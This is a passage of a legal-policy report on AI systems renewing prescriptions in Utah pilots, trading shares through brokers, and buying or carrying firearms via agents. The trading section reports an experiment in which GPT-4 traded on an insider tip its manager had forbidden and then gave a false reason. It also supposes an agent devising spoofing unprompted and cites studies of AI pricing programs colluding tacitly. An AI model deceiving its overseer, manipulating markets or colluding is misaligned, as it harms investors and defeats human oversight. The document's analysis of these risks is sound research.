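| Passed the case to a doctor | This was appropriate | 193 |
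| Passed the case to a doctor | This was overcautious | 87 |

The real sample was much smaller than 1,000. Fierce Healthcare calls it small without giving a number, and reports that the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after its January 2026 launch. That phase covers 250 patients, so the five-month figures probably come from fewer, although some patients requested several renewals. Even with 250 requests, and so 180 recommendations, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%.

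The 97% figure is biased in the software's favour. The second doctor apparently saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approvals and wanted more information in 9% of them, they would have questioned another 59. The state also reports in its slides that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, but that comparison is fair only if second doctors review some of the approvals too.

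Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The company wants the software to pass, though the doctors may still have been honest. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Suppose an 82-year-old man takes the standard dose of apixaban. A blood test in hospital last month showed that his kidneys had got much worse, which at his age usually means he should take half as much. He doesn't mention the test, and Surescripts shows only his prescriptions. The software recommends renewal, and the reviewing doctor, who sees the same facts, agrees, so the case counts as a success in the statistics.

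The Office considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's full health record, which would probably have shown the blood test. It worried that this would shut out people with no regular doctor, so it recommended requiring Doctronic only to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and to record their reasons if they decline.

That is a serious concern for most of the drugs on the list, but it is a weak reason to renew apixaban without knowing how well the patient's kidneys are working. The Office's separate proposal to require current test results for apixaban is better because it applies the strict rule only where missing information is most dangerous.

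### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses may need adjusting and new drugs may interact with old ones.

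The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch. It also reminded the Board that its role was advisory, and complained in a footnote that such letters should result from public meetings. It said the renewals were for specific chronic conditions, although Schedule C includes a cough and cold medicine.

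Prior review by doctors was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but not to the Board's main objection, which is about what happens when that review stops. The state replied that the software must first prove consistently safe, but did not specify how safe.

The Board compared the software with a careful doctor handling a refill, while the Office's memorandum compared it with a doctor working through a queue of requests with little time for each, as often happens. Utah also lets pharmacists issue some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If the software does better than a rushed doctor, patients may benefit even though it falls short of the Board's ideal.

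But the memorandum concedes that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, which is mostly what Doctronic deals with.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the Board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The Next Web (2026) questioned whether a commerce department with a mandate to encourage AI innovation should run such a test. The state and the Board have since set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the Board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

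### The case for access

Going without medicine is dangerous too. The Office cites one estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. It also cites a figure that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A renewal in minutes could be valuable to someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets.

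Easier renewals would prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 of the estimated 125,000 deaths, but Pavelle's figure includes people who cannot afford the medicine, which easier renewals do not make cheaper. Many others forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

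The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits either. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and gave only anecdotes about benefits, such as round-the-clock service in several languages. The Office had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

It could also help if doctors wrote prescriptions that last a year and pharmacists had more freedom to extend them. These reforms would not help someone whose condition has changed, but a renewal from Doctronic might not either. Doctronic's advantage is that it asks the patient questions at each renewal. The value of this depends on how often the answers reveal a problem, which the pilot could measure.

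### Who answers for a bad renewal

If the 82-year-old man has a serious bleed, he can sue Doctronic, because the agreement preserves his legal remedies. But Doctronic's terms of service denied that it could be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office's memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot.

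The Office should have required this before launch. Even if a court would have refused to enforce the terms, a patient who read them might have given up before consulting a lawyer.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says "the courts have not worked out" whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could matter more to an injured patient than the legal theory.

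The man could also sue Dr Novak, since the state has promised only that the Division will not discipline her. She would probably argue that he was never her patient. A malpractice claim usually requires a doctor-patient relationship, and she had not seen his file.

### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah has since approved other pilots, including one in which Legion's software renews maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as common antidepressants. The software may not renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs, and it must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health care that affects up to 500,000 residents.

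In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering initial prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the software analyzes the patient's answers to set questions and images of the patient's face, then chooses from pre-approved treatments. It serves only adults, prescribes only topical treatments, and does not handle severe acne.

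| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may issue | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| A doctor reviews everything in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | A stage of 500 patients |
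| A doctor reviews a sample | Monthly | Monthly | Weekly |

Legion's agreement sets pass marks, which corrects one weakness of Doctronic's. Doctors must agree with the software more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first test, whether counted as 91% or as the more favourable 97%. Legion handles fewer kinds of drugs, so a higher score may be easier to reach. A pass mark also gives the company's doctors a reason to agree with the software, which makes independent reviewers even more important.

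Nolla's software takes a larger step than renewing a prescription, where a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. If it misdiagnoses another skin condition as acne, there may be no earlier diagnosis to contradict it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases.

The wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin or delay effective treatment, whereas the wrong dose of a blood thinner such as apixaban can kill. It therefore seems reasonable for Utah to allow first prescriptions for acne before unsupervised renewals of apixaban. How much review a prescription needs depends more on how dangerous the drug is than on whether the prescription is new.

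Two more pilots, approved at about the same time, had not begun by early October. August AI plans to authorize routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercises for women. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) also reports contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

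### What a state cannot waive

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises two federal questions: whether the software is a medical device that needed review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether only licensed humans may prescribe.

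A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, if the professionals can independently review the basis for its advice. That exemption is hard to claim for software that sends a prescription before any professional has looked at the prescription.

The answer to the prescribing question may depend on Dr Novak's role in the renewal. Doctronic can argue that the renewal comes from a licensed practitioner because her name is on it. But if she made no decision about the patient, she is the prescriber in name only.

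Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends on both Utah and the FDA choosing not to act. Utah promised this in writing for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. The FDA's signal has no fixed term and could change with the agency's leadership.

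The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state involved authorized it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized the system. Prescriptions would no longer need a named human prescriber, which would at least be more honest about the AI's role. But every other practitioner can lose a licence and be made to pay damages, so Congress or the states would need to specify which company is responsible for the software.

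Some states have moved in the opposite direction, at least for therapy. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself, though licensed professionals may use it for administrative work. Nevada also restricted AI mental health care that year. These laws are mainly about conversations, so they might not cover software that only renews antidepressant prescriptions. The ordinary rules on prescribing would still be an obstacle to such software in those states.

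### A licence for software

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework for clinical AI. In an article that TechTarget quotes, Bressman argues that medicine standardized its training to protect patients from "unproven practitioners" and that AI tools that work like clinicians need common standards too.

Utah's slides list a version of this as one of four long-term possibilities. The FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division would discipline it afterwards. The other three are having the software work under a doctor, relying on evidence from structured trials, and overseeing the software throughout its life.

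The pilots already resemble a residency, in which a new doctor begins under close supervision and gradually gains independence. But the company could replace the software after it had passed this stage, just as it could after the software had passed a bar exam. Mello warns of a related danger, "scope creep", in which a maker may be able to change a system significantly with much less scrutiny once people have accepted it.

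Doctronic already has a reason to change its system. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some of its referrals overcautious. Approving all of those would raise its approval rate from 72% to about 81%. The old version had treated these extra cases as doubtful, so its agreement rate would be a poor guide to them. The state says it is in no hurry for this to happen, but neither Schedule A nor Schedule B requires Doctronic to return to the first phase after a change.

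A rule that every update restarts the process would be too strict. Doctronic spent at least seven months in the first phase, so at that pace a company that updated its software twice a year would never leave that phase. A licence could require the company to run each new version on past cases before releasing it. Independent doctors would review every case in which the new version gave a different result, and the state could require supervision again if they found too many mistakes. This review would not show whether the new version asks patients worse questions, because the past cases already contain the patients' answers. Doctors would still have to check some new patients themselves to find that out.

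## Trading and investment decisions

Dr Ruiz needs a licence to prescribe a drug but not to buy shares. Anyone may trade with their own money, regardless of skill, and American law mostly regulates people who trade for others or advise them. The main regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers shares and other securities; the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which covers futures and similar contracts; and FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under SEC oversight.

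### Trading your own money

Suppose Dr Ruiz puts $10,000 into a brokerage account and lets her AI agent trade it. She needs no licence, because the money is hers. She could also let the agent manage her brother's account as a favour, since the federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers only people who advise "for compensation". If she ran this as a business and charged for it, she might have to register as an investment adviser.

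Several retail brokers now invite customers to connect an agent. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to them on 27 May, on these terms:

- The agent trades from a separate account and can spend only what the customer has put there.
- The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.
- Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.
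- The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders.

The agent may be able to see more of the customer's assets than it can spend. The Information reports that it can also analyze the holdings in her other Robinhood accounts.

In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, for people who don't want to set up their own. Customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents but did not yet offer built-in ones on this scale.

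Customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood by late September, up from 70,000 in early July. That is only about 0.5% of its 29 million customers. According to Robinhood's announcement, the agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but they presumably include looking up a price.

If the agent loses Dr Ruiz's $10,000 on bad trades, whether she can blame the broker may depend on whether it recommended anything. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest only when it makes a recommendation. If she picked an outside agent and connected it herself, Robinhood's disclaimer seems reasonable, since people have run their own trading programs through brokers for years.

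The disclaimer is less convincing for the built-in agents, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, connects them to market data and sets them up. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises an agent that "comes ready to scan the market" and "review your portfolio", but the small print on the same page describes a third-party agent that Robinhood does not supervise. According to Roberts, Robinhood compares the agents' suggestions to what a customer might read on the internet or hear from a friend.

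FINRA's predecessor considered a similar question in its 2001 guidance on online brokers. It said that a broker's software made a recommendation if it used a customer's goals and finances to show her particular securities to buy, but not if it only let her search for shares by her own criteria. A built-in agent that reads Dr Ruiz's portfolio and picks three shares for her looks much more like the first kind of software, whereas an agent that she tells to buy $200 of Ford does not.

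### Trading for clients

Suppose that Dr Ruiz instead hires a stockbroker and tells him to trade as he sees fit. Under FINRA's Rule 3260, he may do this only if she has given written authority to "a stated individual or individuals" and his firm has accepted the account. The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account often for excessive trading. Without written authority, he can choose only the time and price of a trade. If she asks for 100 Ford shares today, he can decide when during the day to buy them.

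The form can name only an individual, so it can name the stockbroker who uses an AI agent as his tool, but not the agent itself. If the agent decides on 200 orders a day and the stockbroker looks at none of them, his name on the form does little to protect Dr Ruiz, just as Dr Novak's name does little to protect a patient whose file she never saw.

Investment advisers have more freedom. The Advisers Act does not require a named human to make each decision, and "robo-advisers", which manage portfolios by software, have operated as registered advisers for well over a decade. They resemble the authorized companies that answer for self-driving cars, except that the SEC does not test an adviser's software before registering the firm. A registered adviser has a fiduciary duty to put its clients' interests first and disclose its conflicts of interest.

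Under a 2019 SEC interpretation, a broker with lasting, unlimited discretion over a customer's account generally has to register as an adviser as well. If a built-in agent is the broker's tool rather than the customer's, a customer who turns off trade approvals might be giving the broker discretion, in which case both Rule 3260 and the Advisers Act would apply.

Since 2017, FINRA has also required a broker's employees to pass the securities traders' exam and register if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a strategy that trades shares automatically. If the firm buys a finished strategy and doesn't significantly change it, the employee who monitors its performance has to register.

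A language model may devise a new trading strategy and drop it within hours, without any employee of the broker designing it. The engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic who trained the model don't work for the broker, so the registration rule doesn't cover them. The natural solution would be to register the person who monitors the model.

### Is the provider an unregistered adviser?

Under the Advisers Act, an investment adviser is any person or company in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, whether or not they work for a broker. A provider that charges for an agent that picks shares seems to fit this description, even if most of its customers use the agent for other things.

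Providers can cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) to argue that they are not investment advisers. The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration after he was convicted of several offences, then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court let him continue because the Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine publications of general and regular circulation from its definition of an adviser, and every subscriber received the same impersonal advice. That reasoning fits poorly with an agent that studies Dr Ruiz's own holdings before it chooses investments.

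*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) is a closer precedent, although it arose under the similar law for futures. A company sold a computer program that gave signals to buy and sell currency futures, and advertised that users should follow them without second-guessing. A federal appeals court held that the company needed to register as a trading adviser. Free speech did not protect the signals, because they worked "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Those customers still had to place the orders themselves, but with approvals turned off, Dr Ruiz does not.

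Registration is difficult to apply because it covers the whole company, while the same software may advise one user and only carry out orders for another. Requiring registration would make sense for a provider that markets an agent for choosing investments, but not for one that publishes a general model that someone else connects to a broker. A provider that takes a fee on each trade might also have to register as a broker.

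If the agent had already lost Dr Ruiz's money, registration would help her less than she might expect. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed clients to cancel an adviser's unlawful contract and recover what they had paid under it, but not to sue for damages under the Advisers Act. She might get her subscription back, but she would need another claim, such as fraud or breach of contract, to recover the $10,000.

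### What regulators have said

FINRA first discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. FINRA's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and that badly designed rewards could lead them to harm investors or markets. Under the chapter, brokers' existing duty to supervise applies to AI as it does to any other tool.

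A month later, in the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, senior FINRA official Ruppert described the kinds of agent firms were beginning to explore, including some that devise strategies and execute trades. Ruppert added that the post created no new requirements.

The next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests, among other safeguards, that firms keep their agents out of trading, payment and account-changing systems altogether. It is odd that a professional firm should keep its agent away from the trading system when an amateur can connect an agent from her phone, though one justification is that the amateur risks only her own money.

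The SEC has mostly held back from making new rules. In 2023 it proposed rules on conflicts of interest in software that brokers and advisers use to steer investors, but it withdrew them in June 2025. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) praises the agency for letting electronic trading systems develop for several years in the 1990s before writing rules to fit them. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that Atkins sees no need for an entirely new regime for AI. He has suggested possible rules on when trading software makes its supplier a broker or dealer.

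In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about AI agents at retail brokers, including whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any of its duties and when an agent's developer has to register. They asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply.

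In October the SEC (2026) listed "super intelligence" among the subjects its examiners would look at in the coming year. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use this term for AI.

Like FINRA, the CFTC's staff reminded firms in a December 2024 advisory that existing rules apply whether or not they use AI.

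In February 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued more specific rules for retail customers who trade by algorithm. The rules treat the broker as the principal and the algorithm's supplier as the broker's agent, so an unhappy customer has a licensed company to complain to. If users cannot see or reproduce the algorithm's logic, as is probably the case with most AI agents, its supplier must register as a research analyst. People who write their own programs have to register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if the programs send orders above a certain rate.

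### Controls at the gate

Some of the most useful rules apply to whoever connects traders to the market, whatever is doing the trading. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that:

- stop orders that would take a customer past a credit limit set in advance
- reject orders that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to be duplicates
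- block trades that the customer is not allowed to make

With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It cannot leave them to the customer or to an AI company. Retail brokers often pass customers' orders to a larger trading firm, and whichever firm sends an order to the exchange must check it.

In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital installed new code on seven of the eight servers that handled retail orders, but a technician forgot the eighth. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. On the morning of 1 August, the old function began sending out orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, and the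 trades lost it over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Merely telling an AI agent not to overspend would likewise not block its orders.

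Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC had to show only that the controls were inadequate, not that anyone had meant to flood the market.

Since 2018, EU rules on algorithmic trading have required firms to test an algorithm before using it, review their systems every year, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A firm that lets clients trade directly on a market under the firm's trading code remains responsible for making sure that the clients' orders follow the rules.

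These controls mainly protect the market and other traders. Suppose Dr Ruiz's agent buys and sells $10,000 of shares ten times a day, and each purchase or sale costs her 0.05% because of the gap between buying and selling prices. No single order is too large, but she loses about 1% of her money every day, or about 18% over 20 trading days, even if the agent's choices are no worse than average. FINRA's Rule 3260 forbids excessive trading when a broker has discretion over the account. When her own agent has that discretion, she has to notice excessive trading herself.

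### Proving intent from a program

Checks on orders before they reach the market catch mistakes better than manipulation, because a manipulative order can look normal by itself. American law usually requires scienter, meaning knowledge or intent, to punish manipulation. When a program trades, a court has to find scienter in a person.

In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), this was fairly easy. Michael Coscia traded futures in 2011 with a program that worked like this:

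1. It placed a small order to sell slightly above the current price.
2. It placed large orders to buy, which made demand look strong and pushed the price up.
3. Once the small order had sold at the higher price, it cancelled the large ones.
4. It then did the same in reverse, to buy back at a lower price.

Coscia's cycle of placing and cancelling orders could take less than a second, and it earned him about $1.4 million in ten weeks. This is spoofing, which a 2010 statute defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling orders is legal and very common, so whether Coscia had broken the law depended on what he intended when he placed them.

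The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". The program also cancelled the large orders if they were at risk of being filled, which makes little sense for someone who wants to trade. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict and his three-year sentence.

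Now suppose Dr Ruiz tells her AI agent only to "make money", and it works out the same trick in a thinly traded stock.

| Evidence | Coscia | Dr Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | He asked for a decoy | "Make money" |
| Design of the program | It cancelled large orders that were about to be filled | A general model that decides afresh each time |
| Trading record | Almost none of the large orders went through | Possibly identical |
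| Testimony of the builder | The programmer described the plan | The provider's engineers never discussed the stock |

Only the trading record points to manipulation, and it is much weaker without other evidence. It shows what the software did, but not that any person wanted it.

Software can discover market manipulation on its own. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) let a program evolve trading strategies in a simulated market. He had not told it to manipulate prices, but it arrived at manipulation because that was the most profitable strategy.

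Language models can also break rules that they have read. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a firm that was doing badly. Its manager had said that insider trading was forbidden, but when a colleague tipped it off about a coming merger, it traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs and then usually gave the manager a different reason for the trade. GPT-4 is an old model and was deliberately put under pressure, so this rate is weak evidence of how often today's agents would do the same. If a human trader noted in a diary that the tip was risky to use and then gave a false explanation, that would be close to a confession, but it is unclear whose confession it would be if software wrote it.

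### "Make money"

A court could look for scienter in several places. The most obvious is Dr Ruiz's instruction, but a wish to make money, which almost every investor has, is different from an intent to deceive.

Her later conduct might matter more. If she read the agent's log, saw that it was placing orders only to cancel them, and left it running because the profits were good, a jury could infer that she now intended it to trade that way. Unfortunately, the risk of that inference gives users a reason not to read their agents' logs.

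A court might also find her reckless. Most federal appeals courts accept recklessness as the mental state for securities fraud, meaning that she ignored a danger so obvious that she must have known about it. Few doctors know how spoofing works, so recklessness would be hard to prove against her. It might be easier to prove against a provider that had seen its agent manipulate prices in tests and released it anyway. Spoofing in futures requires more than recklessness, according to CFTC guidance from 2013.

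Prosecutors have already struggled to convict the maker of a trading tool. Jitesh Thakkar's company built software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One feature kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were less likely to be filled. At Thakkar's trial in 2019, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury deadlocked on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A company that sells a general agent to millions of people is much further removed from any particular trade than Thakkar, who built that feature at one customer's request.

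The remaining possibility is to attribute the agent's own "knowledge" to Dr Ruiz, but the rule of imputation does not directly cover software. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the Singapore cryptocurrency case, the relevant knowledge would be that of the engineers, who had never heard of the stock.

The tool view can cause trouble in the other direction. Suppose a patient e-mails Dr Ruiz to move an appointment because the company he runs is about to announce a merger. She and her agent both read the message, and the agent buys $5,000 of the company's shares. Under the SEC's rules, a trade is based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information when making it. Dr Ruiz was aware of the merger, and on the tool view the trade was hers, so she could look guilty of insider trading without having decided to trade. She should still be able to argue that she had no intent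 to deceive. But if she hadn't opened the e-mail, no person on her side would have known about the merger, although a human assistant who read the message and bought the shares could go to prison.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids much of this problem. An order can count as manipulation, and lead to fines or other administrative penalties, if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, even if nobody intended it to. A trader can defend herself by showing that she had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. Criminal punishment generally still requires intent. This seems the better approach for AI agents, because Dr Ruiz could have to give up the profits from manipulation she never thought of without being treated as a fraudster.

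### Algorithms that learn to collude

Traders can also harm a market without placing misleading orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with a few well-informed traders, other investors who traded partly at random, and a market maker who set the price. Each informed trader was a simple learning program that kept a score for each possible action, usually chose the one with the highest score, and sometimes experimented. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

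In a competitive market, informed traders buy heavily when they know that a share is too cheap, which quickly pushes up the price. If they all hold back, the price moves less and each earns more. The researchers measured how far the programs had gone in this direction by comparing their profits with two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means that the programs earned only the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earned as much as a perfect cartel. For example, if each program would earn $100 under competition and $120 in a cartel, an actual profit of $115 gives a score of 0.75. The programs repeatedly learned to earn more than the competitive profit.

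The trading programs came to restrain their trading in two ways. One arose when there was little random trading, so the price revealed whether any of them had traded too aggressively. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves for a while, and the threat of this response kept them all restrained, much as it does in a human cartel.

With more random trading, the price no longer revealed which program had stopped cooperating, but profits stayed high because the programs learned to avoid bold trades. If a bold trade did badly through bad luck, the program gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the score. The program did correct scores that were too high through good luck, because it kept repeating those trades until their scores fell to a realistic level. The remaining errors therefore all favoured caution, a pattern the researchers call "artificial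 stupidity". Whether there was more or less random trading, prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew, and other investors got worse prices.

Language models work very differently from these programs, but some evidence suggests they can reach a similar result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing products. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

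Foster and Sherman also worry about herding, in which many agents with similar training buy or sell together. The evidence on this is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at American central banks, repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information. But they could be led to herd where herding was profitable when the researchers guided them to maximize profit, which is roughly the instruction a person gives by telling an agent to "make money".

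American competition law does little about collusion of this kind, because a cartel requires an agreement and these programs never made one. A broker's controls would not stop it either, since nothing is wrong with any single order. Regulators might do better to look for it before the software reaches the market. EU firms already have to test their algorithms. A regulator could also require the provider of a popular agent to run many copies of it against each other in a simulated market and report what they earned.

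## Firearms: buying, carrying and firing through software

Dr Ruiz may let software trade her own money, even if it trades badly. She has much less freedom with guns, because American law regulates who buys, possesses and fires them. No American court appears to have decided a case about an AI agent doing any of these things, so the answers have to come from older statutes and cases.

### Buying

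With narrow exceptions, a federally licensed dealer may sell a gun only to a buyer who comes to the shop in person. The dealer checks her photo ID, runs her name through a federal database and keeps a record of the sale. The buyer also fills in Form 4473, which asks whether she is the "actual transferee/buyer", and certifies that her answers are true. Knowingly giving a false answer is a felony.

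Under ordinary contract law, Dr Ruiz's brother could buy the gun for her with her money. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, did this for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, hoping his old police ID would get a discount on a Glock. Alvarez sent him a cheque for $400. Abramski stated on the form that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check, and gave the gun to Alvarez. Prosecutors charged Abramski with making a false statement, even though Alvarez could legally have bought the gun himself.

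Abramski argued that the statute covered only the person at the counter. The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. The majority opinion, by Kagan (2014), in *Abramski v. United States*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The dealer has to identify and check the "person" who is acquiring the gun.
2. If that meant whoever stood at the counter, a felon could send a friend with a clean record, and the dealer would check the wrong person.
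3. Police who traced a gun from a crime scene would also find only the friend.
4. So the "person" is whoever is really paying for the gun and is meant to end up with it.
5. It makes no difference that Alvarez would have passed the check, because the dealer never had the chance to run it.

The four dissenters thought that Congress had deliberately regulated only the sale at the dealer's counter. Someone may buy a gun and resell it later, and under the form, a person who buys a gun for a genuine gift is its actual buyer. Kagan replied that Alvarez was different because he had arranged in advance to pay for the gun and take it.

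If Dr Ruiz's brother buys gloves for her, the purchase is hers, so she can stay at home. The Court also treated the Glock as Alvarez's purchase, but because it was a gun, this meant he had to go to the shop himself.

An AI agent can therefore handle every step before the buyer visits the dealer, including comparing models, finding a dealer with the right one in stock, reserving it and paying. A gun bought online normally goes to a licensed dealer near the buyer, and that dealer carries out the checks. The agent cannot appear or show ID in the buyer's place, and she must complete her part of the form herself.

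An agent could, however, hire someone to buy the gun. Kagan warned that on Abramski's reading, a person could buy a gun without leaving home by sending "a hired deliveryman". Suppose Dr Ruiz tells her agent to have a handgun at her house by Friday, and it books a courier through an errands app. If the courier knowingly signs as the actual buyer, he commits the crime Abramski was convicted of. Dr Ruiz could be an accomplice if she knew about the plan, but perhaps not if she only learned of it when the courier arrived.

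Federal law does not generally require a background check when one private person sells a gun to another in the same state, although many states do. A private seller still commits a crime if she knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer is legally barred from owning a gun. If Dr Ruiz's agent sells her old handgun online, and the buyer mentions in a message that he has been to prison for robbery, Dr Ruiz may never have seen the message. It is unclear whether she would then have had reasonable cause to believe that he was barred. Her excuse would be weaker if she had told the agent not to bother her with messages.

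### Carrying and possessing

A carry permit covers one named person. Before issuing it, the state usually checks that person's background and often requires training. More than half the states now let most adults carry a handgun without a permit, but each person who carries a gun must still be old enough and not barred from having one.

It is less clear who is carrying a gun that travels without its owner. Suppose Dr Ruiz leaves her handgun in the locked glove compartment of a self-driving car and sends the car to collect her brother. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a person "carries" a gun if she knowingly has it in a vehicle she accompanies, even in a locked glove compartment. The case concerned longer sentences for drug offenders, not permits, but it suggests that nobody is carrying the gun while the car is empty. Once her brother gets in, he may be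 carrying it if he knows it is there.

Dr Ruiz still possesses the gun during the journey. The Supreme Court explained in *Henderson v. United States* (2015) that a person has constructive possession of something if she lacks physical custody of it but has the power and intent to control it. Tony Henderson, who had lost the right to possess guns because of a felony conviction, wanted the FBI to transfer his collection to a friend. The Court held that a judge could allow this if Henderson would have no control over the guns afterwards.

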